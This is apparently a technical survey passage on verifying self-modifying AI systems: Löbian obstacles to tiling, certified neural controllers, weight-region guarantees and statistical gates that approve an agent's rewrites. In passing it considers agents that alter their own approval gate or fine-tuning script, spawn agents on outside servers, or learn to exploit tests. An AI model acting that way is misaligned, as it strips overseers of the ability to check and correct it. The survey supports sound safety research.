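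### From proof to probability

In the same year, Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Its proof relies on certainty at every step, and an agent that assigns probabilities to statements doesn't need to be certain about its successor. This removes an obstacle to trusting a successor, but it doesn't show that the agent will do so.

One positive result came from *Logical Induction* (2016) by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, which describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The system sets its probabilities like prices in a betting market, so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A system that meets this condition gradually comes to trust its later judgements. Roughly, on the assumption that it will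 give a statement a probability above 90% after more computation, its present probability for that statement is at least about 90%.

This is a weaker form of the trust that Löb's theorem forbids. It holds only in the limit, so it provides no bound for the first hundred nights or any other fixed number. It also applies to one unchanging procedure that runs for longer, not to a successor with different code. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) also note in *Understanding Trust* that the early beliefs of such a system can be almost anything.

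### Agents with no reason to rewrite themselves

Demski and colleagues instead ask when an agent that maximises expected utility would have no reason to change how it makes decisions, even if it could. They describe their results as mathematical sketches.

In their model, a policy is a table that gives an action for every observation the agent might make. A self-modifying action changes entries in this table. The agents follow updateless decision theory, which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before making its observation.

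In one thought experiment, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. An ordinary agent that sees heads will refuse, since paying can no longer gain it anything. Before the toss, it would therefore want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. An updateless agent already pays on heads, so it doesn't need to rewrite itself.

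Their first theorem covers agents that choose the whole table at once. It assumes that the environment is fair, meaning that utility depends only on what the agent does, not on how it decides. For every policy that includes a self-modification, there is then another policy that behaves identically without one. The two have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

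The fairness assumption excludes an environment that penalizes agents for being written in C++ rather than Python. It also excludes the most common reason for rewriting a program, which is to do the same thing with less computation. Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with the theorem because no version of the agent ever has to trust another if a single calculation fixes every action in advance.

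A more realistic agent chooses each action when it needs to, but such agents can fail to coordinate with themselves. Suppose someone asks an agent twice to press a red or a green button, and erases its memory of the first choice in between. The agent gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice will be green with probability *q*, then green is worth 10*q* dollars and red is worth 5(1 − *q*). It therefore presses red if *q* is below one third, and would have been better off rewriting itself to press green.

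The second theorem simply assumes that such problems don't arise, which Demski and colleagues call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". The third goes further into the agent's reasoning and needs five assumptions:

- Each self-modification fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and can't force a further self-modification.
- Forcing a response by rewriting is worth exactly as much as giving that response without being forced.
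- The agent knows that its actions will be the ones its decision rule picks, though not which actions those are.
- The best response to one observation is still the best when the agent also takes into account its best response to the other.
- The agent expects to do at least as well by picking the best-looking response later as by fixing the best response now.

Under these assumptions the agent gains nothing from a rewrite, because the response it would force is worth no more than the one the agent will choose later. The agent reaches this conclusion without knowing its later choice, so the theorem satisfies the Vingean principle, but only barely. Demski and colleagues compare the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

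The theorem leaves three further gaps for a system that learns by a stochastic process. First, it shows that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself, but the agent may be indifferent and so could still do it. Second, the model requires every self-modification to work exactly as intended, whereas the coding agent's nightly fine-tuning draws its records at random and can have many different results. Third, the theorem is about what the agent prefers, but training can change its weights, and with them its preferences, even if the agent had no reason to want this.

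Demski and colleagues also see a limit specific to learning agents. An agent can learn from experience whether a temporary change was a good idea, but it can't learn this about a change that affects its behaviour permanently, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

### Errors that shrink on average

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* is a later attempt to remove the unrealistic self-knowledge from the third theorem. It is self-published by Ed, a doctoral student in mathematics who gives only a first name, so its proofs deserve more caution than those in a reviewed paper.

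The note first allows the agent to misjudge the value of its later choice by up to ε. This error does not grow in the rest of the argument, so the agent prefers a self-modification by at most ε. The note then considers an agent that faces the same decisions repeatedly and learns from the rewards. Under further assumptions, the average error over the first *T* rounds falls to zero as *T* grows.

An average error that falls to zero still allows infinitely many large errors. Suppose the agent badly misjudges a self-modification in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and every later round whose number is a perfect square. After a million rounds it has made 1,000 bad misjudgements, but the average error is a thousandth of the size of each. Any one of them could lead to a permanent and harmful rewrite, however low the average. The result therefore doesn't refute the argument that small risks add up over many rewrites,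 because that argument concerns the chance of even one failure.

The further assumptions are also demanding. The agent's estimates must eventually match the true rewards, and no efficient betting strategy must be able to exploit its probabilities. In one version of the result, the likelihood of each response to one observation must not depend on how the agent responds to the other. A second version drops this condition, but the agent may then settle on a suboptimal policy.

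In a third version, the agent commits to trying every combination of responses infinitely often, but less and less frequently. According to the note, this doesn't require trying irreversible rewrites, because the agent can choose the response that a rewrite would force without making the rewrite. The method works only for decisions that recur, and only if each combination's average reward stays constant. The coding agent's tasks change from month to month, so its rewards probably would not meet that condition.

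### Does a learning system need such proofs?

Some critics doubted from the start that Löb's theorem was relevant to real AI systems. People revise their beliefs and habits all the time without proving that their future reasoning will be sound, and they don't seem to run into the obstacle. One critic, who worked on program verification, added that an agent can choose successors that are easy to check. The agent could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups, list every transition that might occur between groups, and verify that none leads to a bad group. This kind of check always finishes, and engineers have used such methods successfully on fairly complex programs.

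A defender of the research replied that this works for the first successor but perhaps not for the millionth. Its predecessor will have designed it on principles that nobody now understands, so neither the engineers nor the first version can check its details. They would have to argue that it is safe because a safe version built it, and Löb's theorem applies to that argument. The defender also doubted that human reasoning was reliable enough to copy in an agent that has to get a very long series of rewrites right.

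Another critic thought there might be billions of equally plausible models of a self-improving AI, such as a national economy or a chess program that adjusts how it values positions, so work on any one of them would probably be irrelevant. Yudkowsky answered that a first formal model is useful even if it is wrong, because it lets researchers state exactly what it fails to cover. He argued that, similarly, someone who can't say how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power is too confused about the game to write a program that plays well with limited power.

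Developers have since built self-modifying systems without solving the problem, which supports the critics on one point. Training produces the coding agent's candidate successors, and an external gate tests them. The agent doesn't approve them by reasoning about them, so Löb's theorem doesn't come up. But this process also gives the company no guarantee about the millionth version, only a test result for each version in turn. The defender's question about long chains of rewrites would apply again if the agent took over the design of the gate.

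### A top level that never changes

If the difficulty comes from an agent having to approve changes to its own reasoning, one could forbid such changes. A participant in the 2013 discussion suggested an AI with a fixed thinking algorithm, a fixed decision algorithm that contains its goal, and a changeable store of beliefs. Another imagined a robot that bakes cakes inside a box containing a button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any action or edit to the robot's code that has a real chance of causing the button to be pressed. The module could presumably approve a faster sorting routine, and the puppy would be safe as long as the module couldn't approve a faulty replacement for itself.

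Engineers can avoid the Löbian obstacle for a property they can state precisely by arguing from outside the system that every version will have it. With proof-carrying code, for example, they can argue that every version of a coding agent will obey a rule about directories, provided that the agent can't change the axioms or the proof checker. No version then has to prove that its own axioms are trustworthy.

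Schmidhuber objects to fixed components because the system can never improve them. Marcus Hutter's earlier designs had a fixed proof searcher, which Schmidhuber says typically slows them by far more than a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. That slowdown is a good reason to let the agent rewrite its searcher, but a much weaker reason to let it rewrite the checker, since checking a finished proof is fast. However, a fixed checker prevents the agent from adopting stronger axioms, so it must forgo some safe rewrites that only those axioms could justify.

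The protection also covers only changes that pass through the checker. If the agent can start a second agent on another company's server, the proofs need to cover that action too. A researcher who works on tiling raised the related worry that training might produce a part of a learned model that pursues its own aims and has its own view of self-improvement. Fixing the code around the model doesn't rule this out.

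The participant who suggested the fixed decision algorithm also noticed the problem that a goal has meaning only in combination with beliefs. The company could fix the goal "write patches that satisfy the customer" in code that never changes, but what counts as a satisfied customer would still depend on the model's weights, which change every night.

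## Learned controllers with certified failure probabilities

A controller is a program that repeatedly reads a machine's state, such as its position and speed, and chooses its next action. If the controller is a small neural network and engineers know how the machine responds, they can prove an upper limit on the controller's probability of failure, even when random disturbances affect every step. This is about the strongest formal guarantee anyone has given for a learned component in a random environment. The method comes from *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022). It covers reach-avoid tasks, in which the machine must reach a target without first entering an unsafe state.

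### A number for every state

The machine's next state depends on its present state *x*, the controller π and a random disturbance ω:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ), ωₜ)

The engineers must know the function *f* and the distribution of ω. They choose the starting, target and unsafe states, and a probability of success *p* that they want to prove. They then train a second neural network, which gives each state a number V(x). This number works roughly as a danger score, and it is a valid certificate if it meets four conditions:

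1. V(x) ≥ 0 for every state.
2. V(x) ≤ 1 for every starting state.
3. V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) for every unsafe state.
4. For some fixed ε > 0, E[V(next state)] ≤ V(x) − ε at every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p).

The fourth condition makes the score a supermartingale until the machine reaches the target or the score reaches 1/(1 − *p*). By Ville's inequality, a score that starts at 1 or below has a probability of at most 1 − *p* of ever reaching 1/(1 − *p*), and the machine can't become unsafe unless the score reaches that level. Because the score can't go below zero, it can't keep falling by ε on average forever, so eventually either the machine reaches the target or the score reaches 1/(1 − *p*). The machine therefore eventually reaches the target safely with probability at least *p*.

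For example, suppose a robot moves along a corridor one metre at a time. Its charger is at position 0, it starts at position 1, and there is a staircase at position 5. The controller always tries to move towards the charger, but the floor is slippery. The robot moves the right way with probability 0.8 and the wrong way with probability 0.2. The engineers propose this score:

| Position | 0 (charger) | 1 (start) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (stairs) |
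|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |

From position 2, the expected next score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6, which is below 3. At every position from 1 to 4, the expected next score is about 87% of the present one, so it falls by at least 0.13. The score at the stairs is 81, so the robot reaches its charger with probability at least 80/81, or about 98.8%. An exact calculation gives a 0.29% chance of falling down the stairs, about a quarter of the certificate's 1.2% bound, so a better score would give a tighter bound.

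### Checking infinitely many states

The corridor has only four positions where the expected score has to fall. A pendulum has infinitely many combinations of angle and speed, so Žikelić and colleagues check a grid of states and add a margin for the gaps. If τ is the grid spacing, and *K* limits how quickly the quantities in condition 4 can change between grid points, the verifier requires

E[V(next state)] < V(x) − τK

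at each grid point. If *K* is 100 and the score falls by 0.1 on average, the spacing has to be below 0.001. A square region 1.4 units wide then needs about 2 million grid points. With the same spacing in five dimensions, it would need about 5 × 10¹⁵.

The two networks learn in rounds. After each round, the verifier looks for places where a condition fails, and these become extra training examples for the next round. Training stops when the verifier finds no violations or time runs out. In the experiments, each network had two hidden layers of 128 units, or roughly 17,000 weights, and the time limit was three hours. All three tasks had two-dimensional states. The table gives the highest certified probability of success.

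| Task | Controller trained for 100 rounds, then adjusted with the certificate | Controller trained for 20 rounds, then fixed | Controller trained for 20 rounds, then adjusted with the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2-D system | 93.3% | none | 96.7% |
| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | none | none |
| Collision avoidance | 90.4% | none | 80.9% |

"None" means the search found no valid certificate in time, which doesn't prove the controller was unsafe. Even the successful certificates allow failure rates of 3% to 19%, which are far too high for most safety-critical machines.

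Higher probabilities are hard to certify because they require a steeper score. In the pendulum task, the nearest unsafe state is 0.3 units from the starting region. To prove a success rate of 99.9999%, the score has to climb from 1 to a million over that distance, so its slope must exceed 3 million somewhere. A steep score makes *K* large, which makes the grid impossibly fine. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, avoid this by training the network to output the logarithm of the score. It then has to climb only from 0 to 13.8, with a slope of about 46. The fourth condition becomes

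log E[exp V(next state)] ≤ V(x) − ε

They also calculate tighter limits on how quickly a network's output can change, since finding the exact limit is intractable. With both improvements, they certify success rates as high as 99.9999%.

Adding dimensions is harder. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends the method to machines that move continuously rather than in steps, and illustrates it with a pendulum. In *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), Kong, Escobar and colleagues divide the states into cells, calculate the worst possible violation in each cell, and train the network until every violation is zero. If training succeeds, the network is already certified. This works for up to about five dimensions.

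For systems with at least ten dimensions, Kong and colleagues check random samples of states instead. They can then claim with high confidence that the conditions hold in all but a small share of states. That alone doesn't bound the probability of failure, because the controller might steer the machine into the remaining states.

Reinforcement learning may make certificates easier to obtain. Many of its methods already estimate a value function, which is the expected total of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. If the only reward is for being at the target, the value rises on average as the machine approaches, so a constant minus the value falls on average, much as condition 4 requires. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* for controllers that meet their specification with probability 1.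 They tested it on a finite grid world, where they could calculate the values exactly. An approximate value function learned by a network would still need checking, and the result doesn't cover a controller that succeeds 99% of the time.

### When the controller keeps learning

A certificate applies to one controller. But only the fourth condition, the expected decrease, involves the controller, so after an update the engineers can keep the old score and recheck only that condition.

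Suppose an update makes the corridor robot faster but clumsier, so that it moves towards the charger with probability 0.7. At position 1, the expected next score is 0.7 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.13. This is above the current score of 1, so the old certificate is no longer valid. A new score that doubles at each position instead of tripling meets the conditions, but it reaches only 16 at the stairs, so the certified probability of success drops to about 94%.

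The original score remains valid for any controller that moves the right way with a probability above 0.75. Engineers don't need a new certificate for each update if they can keep every version above this threshold by some fixed margin. The controller can even change in the middle of a trip, because the expected score decreases at every step whichever version is running. The 1.2% limit then covers the whole trip, however many times the controller changes. But each new trip carries a new risk, and at 1.2% per trip the chance of at least one fall in 100 trips would be 71%.

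For a neural controller, rechecking the decrease means going through the grid again. None of the poorly trained controllers could be certified as they were, but adjusting the controller and the certificate together worked on two of the three tasks. This suggests that a company that lets a controller learn freely and looks for a certificate afterwards may not find one.

### Regions of weights verified in advance

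The condition "above 0.75" defines a set of acceptable controllers before anyone knows which one training will produce. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) do something similar for a network's weights. They calculate a range for each weight such that every combination of weights within these ranges keeps a required accuracy on an earlier task. Later training can use any data and any algorithm. If it pushes a weight to 0.37 and the range ends at 0.35, the procedure sets the weight to 0.35.

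Random draws in later training therefore can't break the guarantee. An agent that rewrites its own fine-tuning script can't break it either, as long as the agent can't alter the step that resets the weights. This is close to what the company with the coding agent wants, but the guarantee covers only average accuracy on the earlier kind of task, so an agent could meet it and still delete an archive.

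To find the ranges, the researchers calculate the lowest and highest output that a layer could produce, then pass this interval on to the next layer. The interval tends to widen with each layer. In a chain of ten layers with one weight each, letting every weight vary by 10% lets the output vary between 35% and 259% of its original value. In real networks, the calculated interval also becomes much wider than the true one as depth and width increase. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of a deep network may have almost no room to change.

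The guarantee also needs a statistical margin, because the researchers can measure accuracy only on a sample. For *N* independent examples and an accepted chance of error β, the margin is

√(log(1/β) / 2N)

With 500 examples and β = 5%, this margin is 5.5 percentage points. If the coding agent's incumbent passes 71% of 500 tasks, the formula could certify a pass rate of at most 65.5%, even for a region that contains only the incumbent. The calculation takes the worst case over the region for each example, so one margin can cover every later update that stays in the region, provided the examples were not used to choose the region.

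The volume of a region was a poor measure of its usefulness. The search found larger regions as it continued, but the regions that left the most room for learning a second task appeared early. The later ones gave more freedom mainly to weights that hardly mattered. A better measure is how well the network can still learn. In one test, a small image classifier learned two handwritten digits, then had to learn two more while staying inside its region. Its accuracy on the second pair averaged 20%. When the researchers used some data from the second task to decide which weights needed freedom, accuracy rose to 73%, with a standard deviation of at least 15 points between seeds. Without such data, the best result was 39%.

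Computing the region took about 13 seconds, and the whole procedure took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training. But the researchers certified all the weights only for a small classifier with two convolutional layers and one further layer. For a larger image network and several language-model embeddings, they froze most of the network and certified only a small classifier on top. If the company did this, the agent could learn only through its last layers. Each further task the company wants to protect can also shrink the region, because the weights have to stay inside the regions for all the tasks at once.

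Another approach is to define the region by what the developer has released. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning after deployment is the loss of certification, since test reports and safety reviews apply to one exact set of weights. It proposes training that provably keeps the weights within a region where the released 4-bit file does not change. But a model that has learned something will answer some questions differently, so an old test of the file doesn't automatically apply to the updated model.

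### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues propose a much broader version of such guarantees in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They call a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that depends on three components:

- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, a property that the system is supposed to have;
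- a verifier, which establishes that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model.

In the simple case of the corridor robot, the world model consists of the corridor and the probability of slipping. The specification is to reach the charger before the stairs with probability at least 98.8%, and the verifier checks the score at four positions. For a powerful AI, the world model should cover every effect that matters to the specification and overestimate the possible effects where it can't be exact.

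In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro make a related proposal that people use only AI systems that provably meet human-written requirements. To avoid verifying huge neural networks, they suggest using AI to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that a program can check. The proof would cover this code rather than the network, so any ability the extraction missed would be lost.

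One objection is that nobody has an adequate model of the world. If the engineers believe that the robot moves the right way with probability 0.8 but the real figure is 0.7, its true chance of falling is about 2%, which is more than the certificate allows. After surveying the field, Yu (2026) concludes in *Towards Safe World Models* that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety, since errors can spread into decisions and persist through later updates.

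*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that the model need not be complete, and that the detail it needs depends on the specification and the use. Engineers who don't know the exact probability could verify the robot for every value between 0.76 and 0.9. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably Beyond Static Environments* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that people can analyse formally, and points to methods that measure how far a learned model departs from its environment. These replies are convincing for a corridor or a factory, but weaker for an agent that talks to people, because it's hard to know how wide a range of human reactions would be enough. The verifier can also approve fewer actions as that range widens.

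A second objection is that nobody can write a formal specification of harm. Proponents can answer that many useful systems don't need one, because engineers already have precise limits for things like temperature or file access. But proponents who answer this way can no longer claim to cover all harm, since a coding agent with a proven limit on file access could still write insecure code for a customer.

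Scale is another problem. In the certificates of Žikelić and colleagues, each state is two numbers and each network has about 17,000 weights. A model with a billion weights is nearly 60,000 times larger. The size of the state is probably the more serious problem, since the coding agent's state includes its files, its memory and whatever its users have just typed, which is too much for any grid to cover. The most promising solution is to verify a simple program that limits what the network can do, and to use AI to write the proofs.

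### ARIA's programme in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on these ideas through *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme. The programme began with the view that quantitative safety guarantees had received very little research. Its Technical Area 1 was to build a language and platform for world models, specifications and proof certificates. Technical Area 2 was to include a dedicated team for the machine-learning research the approach needed.

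ARIA (2025) explained in November why it had stopped choosing that team shortly before applications closed. The programme's leadership thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed. Progress in the last four or five frontier models also suggested that many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive without ARIA's help. The agency instead put its effort into a broader version of Technical Area 1.

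Nora Ammann has since taken over the programme from Dalrymple. ARIA says it is moving towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics, and turning its tools into open infrastructure. It is also spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. ARIA says their targets range from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

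This aim is more modest than certifying a powerful AI against a model of the world, but it suits a self-modifying system better because a proof about a container stays valid however often the agent inside retrains.

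## Rewriting only after a statistical test

A proof that the coding agent stays inside its container does not show whether tonight's candidate writes better patches than the incumbent. To test that, the company's gate compares their scores on 500 tasks, but small differences in such scores are mostly noise. Suppose a candidate is really one percentage point worse, and the two versions get different results on 10% of tasks. The candidate will still match or beat the incumbent's score, and so pass the gate, about one time in four. After a hundred such candidates, the agent would have adopted about 25 of them and become roughly 25 percentage points worse.

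*PACE* (2026) reports this failure in small language-model agents that rewrote themselves to get better at arithmetic and science questions. A "greedy" gate, which accepts any candidate rewrite that scores higher on a reused test, had a false-acceptance rate of 30% to 100%. Using a statistical test on each candidate lowered the rate to about 0%.

A test with a 5% error rate can err several times in a hundred nights. In *SGM*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) therefore designed a gate that limits errors over the agent's whole history. They call it a Statistical Gödel Machine because, like the original Gödel machine, it justifies each rewrite before making it, but with statistical evidence instead of a proof. They have since revised the paper heavily and withdrawn some of its first results.

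### From proposal to decision

An update goes through five steps:

1. The agent proposes a candidate, by any method. A quick screen on a few tasks can discard weak candidates.
2. The gate freezes the candidate, the incumbent, the test and the rule for when to stop testing.
3. It reserves part of the error budget for this test, and does not refund that part if the candidate fails.
4. It draws fresh tasks at random and runs both versions on each one.
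5. If the evidence is strong enough, the candidate becomes the incumbent. Otherwise the incumbent stays.

Running both versions on the same tasks removes the effect of drawing easy or hard tasks. The simplest test then ignores the tasks on which the versions agree. Suppose they disagree on 60 tasks, and the candidate passes 40 of these while the incumbent passes 20. If the candidate were no better, each disagreement would be at best a fair coin toss, and the chance of 40 or more heads in 60 tosses is about 0.7%. The gate accepts the candidate if the error probability allowed for this test is more than 0.7%.

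This calculation assumes that the gate fixed the number of tasks in advance. If it checked the result after every task and stopped as soon as the candidate looked good, it would make more errors. A test based on betting avoids this problem. The gate starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.2 whenever the candidate does better on a task and by 0.8 whenever it does worse. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the expected stake never rises. The stake is then a supermartingale, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. The gate can therefore check the stake after every task and accept the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 40, with an error rate of at most 2.5%.

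### A budget for the whole history

Write δ for the total error budget and αₖ for the part that the gate reserves for the *k*-th test. Let Eₖ be the event that this test accepts a candidate whose true average score is no higher than the incumbent's. A valid test keeps the probability of Eₖ at or below αₖ, whatever happened in earlier tests. The theorem is that the chance of ever accepting such a candidate is at most δ, provided the αₖ never add up to more than δ:

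P(E₁ or E₂ or …) ≤ P(E₁) + P(E₂) + … ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … ≤ δ

The first inequality, the union bound, holds even when the events are dependent, so the agent can use the results of its first nine tests to design its tenth candidate.

To cover an unlimited number of tests, the gate can reserve

αₖ = δ/[k(k+1)]

Since 1/[k(k+1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), the first *n* parts add up to δ[1 − 1/(n+1)], which is always less than δ. With δ = 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%, and the risk accumulated over successive changes stays below 5%. If the objective also stays fixed, there is at least a 95% chance that the agent's true score never falls, however many candidates it tests.

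If the company knows it will run only 100 tests, it can give each one 0.05%. This is stricter than the shrinking schedule for the first nine tests and more lenient from the tenth on, but it leaves no allowed error for a 101st test. Wu and colleagues count only candidates that get past the screen, so a night with no promising candidate uses none of the allowed error. In their simulations, a standard method of error control made exactly the same decisions as theirs, and they do not claim to have invented new statistics.

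### The price of evidence

The number of test tasks depends on the size of the improvement, *g*, and on the acceptable chance of missing it, β. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the gate uses Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no assumption about how much the scores vary, the number of paired tasks is

n = 2[√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β)]² / g²

This comes to about 92,000 pairs for an improvement of 0.02 (two percentage points) at the tenth test, with δ = 0.05 and a 90% chance of acceptance. The table gives the number for other tests.

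| Test | Error allowance | Pairs needed for a two-point improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 in 40 | 59,000 |
| 10th | 1 in 2,200 | 92,000 |
| 100th | 1 in 202,000 | 126,000 |
| 3,650th (ten years of nights) | 1 in 267 million | 175,000 |
| Billionth | 1 in 20 billion billion | 335,000 |

The number of pairs needed rises slowly with the number of tests because it depends only on the logarithm of the allowance. It rises much faster as improvements get smaller, since halving the improvement quadruples the number of pairs. With 500 tasks, the tenth test could not reliably detect an improvement smaller than 27 points.

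Tests that take account of variation can need far fewer tasks. If the two versions disagree on only 6% of tasks, the test that counts disagreements needs about 3,200 pairs to detect the same two-point improvement at the tenth test. A company whose agent trains on 10,000 finished tasks a night might be able to afford that, but it could not afford 92,000 fresh tasks a night.

### How the gate performed

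In one simulation by Wu and colleagues, an agent adjusts a program that calculates areas under 36 curves. It can choose among seven levels of detail, and it succeeds on a curve if the error is within a set tolerance. The researchers ran 2,000 histories with each gate. At the looser tolerance, the results were:

| Gate | Histories with a false acceptance | Final success rate | Evaluations per history |
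|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screen only | 76.5% | 75.82% | about 320 |
| A separate 5% test for each candidate | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |

The Statistical Gödel Machine prevented the quick screen's false acceptances but used about 8.9 times as many evaluations. Separate tests did just as well with slightly fewer evaluations than the Statistical Gödel Machine. At a stricter tolerance, even the quick screen made no false acceptances, and all three methods ended with the same success rate.

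Separate tests did make more errors in another simulation, where each history had 40 candidates that could be better than, worse than or exactly as good as the incumbent. Between 3.35% and 3.95% of histories with separate tests included a false acceptance, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% with the shared budget, but nearly all the extra errors were changes that made no difference. The shared budget also led to lower final scores in all four versions of the simulation because it rejected more real improvements. When the larger of the two possible gains was 0.10, it accepted 0.3 improvements per history, compared with 1.3 for separate tests. The main reason to use the shared budget is therefore its guarantee. Separate 5% tests don't limit total errors, and the results could be much worse in a history with many more candidates or with an agent that learns to exploit the test.

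The researchers also used the gate on a real neural network that learns to classify photographs from ImageNet-100, which has 100 categories. They trained copies of the incumbent at three learning rates, chose the best copy on one set of images, and tested it against the incumbent on 25,000 random draws from another set. In the first round, the candidate alone was right on 3,941 draws and the incumbent alone on 954, so the gate accepted the candidate. In the second round, the counts were 401 and 405, so the gate kept the incumbent.

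On separate images, the accepted change raised accuracy from 65.36% to 77.35%, and the refused candidate scored 77.39%, so refusing it gave up only 0.04 percentage points. Each test took about half a minute, while training the three copies took over an hour. However, two decisions can't show how often the gate makes wrong decisions over a long history. A separate 5% test would also have refused the second candidate.

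The first version of the paper reported a certified gain of 5.5 points on CIFAR-100, another image set. According to the revision, that figure used a different baseline, and the properly matched gain was about 1.5 points. The first version also presented a gain on the simpler CIFAR-10 as certified, although the lower bounds it gave were negative. The revision no longer counts this result, or a similar one from a simulated lunar lander, as certified.

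The original algorithm also multiplied the betting stakes from successive candidates without resetting them, so a very good candidate could leave the stake high enough for a worse one to pass the test. The revised simulations reset the stake to 1 for each candidate.

### Small losses that pass every test

A gate that requires strict improvement rejects changes that make the agent simpler or cheaper to run but no better. A company might therefore use a non-inferiority test, which allows small losses in performance. These losses can accumulate if the gate compares each candidate only with the version before it.

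In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this problem, which drug researchers call bio-creep. They simulated a diagnostic program judged on its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if it improved one measure and did not lower the other by more than five points. Each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that was lowered alternated from one update to the next. Each update was acceptable, but every two consecutive updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points, so after 20 updates both would be 12.5 points lower.

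The policy that tested each update against the last approved version consistently let the program deteriorate. A policy that tested each update against every previously approved version, with a limited error budget, controlled the decline. A third policy, which compared updates only with the original version, allowed large swings in performance in a simulation where the proposals first improved and then rose and fell in cycles. An update could be much worse than the current version and still be about as good as the original.

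Feng and colleagues avoid running out of budget by returning the part reserved for a test once that test drops out of a moving window. This makes approval easier but weakens the guarantee. In their simulations, they limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in a window reaching back 15 time points. Over ten years of nightly updates, that limit would still allow more than 40 expected bad approvals.

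The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had historically approved only "locked" algorithms, which don't change after approval. In 2019 it proposed that manufacturers describe future changes in advance and set out a procedure for checking them. Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve such plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the intended changes, the tests they must pass and their possible effects. Changes that follow an authorised plan don't need a new application. These plans allow a narrower range of changes than the setting Feng and colleagues studied, where the manufacturer could propose any change. Such a plan would be hard to write for a self-modifying agent that invents its own edits, because the edits have to be described in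 advance.

### Limiting the share of bad changes

A company may accept an occasional bad change if most changes are good. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, therefore limit the expected share of accepted changes that are bad. Their method, TRUST, counts a change as bad if it lowers the true score by at least a chosen tolerance.

TRUST divides the error budget among the tests and multiplies each test's part by one plus the number of changes accepted so far. With a 30% budget split into 30 equal parts, the first test has an error allowance of 1%, and a test that follows nine acceptances has 10%, unless a preset cap is lower. A bad change accepted after nine others makes up at most a tenth of all accepted changes, so that test adds at most a tenth of 10%, or 1%, to the expected share of accepted changes that are bad. Each test therefore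 adds no more than its original part of the budget, and the total is at most 30%. A language model moves some of the budget towards promising candidates, and the guarantee holds even if it allocates the budget badly.

Gao and colleagues tested TRUST on agents that edited their own instructions, memory and workflow, using two language models and three sets of tasks. On average, 45.59% of the changes accepted by a greedy gate brought no improvement, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. The final gains were closer, averaging 23.6 points for the greedy gate and 24.8 for TRUST.

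The 2.78% is a measured result. With this experiment's settings, the theorem guarantees only that the expected share of accepted changes that lower the agent's score by ten points or more is at most 30%. An agent could accept ten changes, three of which each lower its score by ten points, without contradicting the theorem. TRUST was also not clearly more reliable than the gate from *PACE*, which tests each candidate separately. That gate had a lower average share of useless changes, 1.1%, and an average gain of 22.4 points.

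In the same experiment, one version of the Statistical Gödel Machine never accepted a change, and another accepted three across all its runs. Each set of tasks had only 200 validation examples. Even if a test used all of them, Hoeffding's inequality would require an observed gain of more than 19 points at an allowance of 1 in 40, before the allowance began to shrink.

The company can limit the share of bad changes or the chance of any bad change, and which is better depends on whether it can undo them. If a change lowers the pass rate by two points, the company can reinstall last week's version. But if a change lets the agent alter the gate, the company may never get a reliable warning, so a single error matters more than the share of bad changes.

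### Protecting tasks that already work

An agent that repairs its failures can break things that used to work. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse this trade-off in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*. Their agent keeps its language model fixed but edits its harness (the prompts, code and tools around the model). They measure the gain on tasks the agent previously failed separately from changes in its results on tasks it previously completed.

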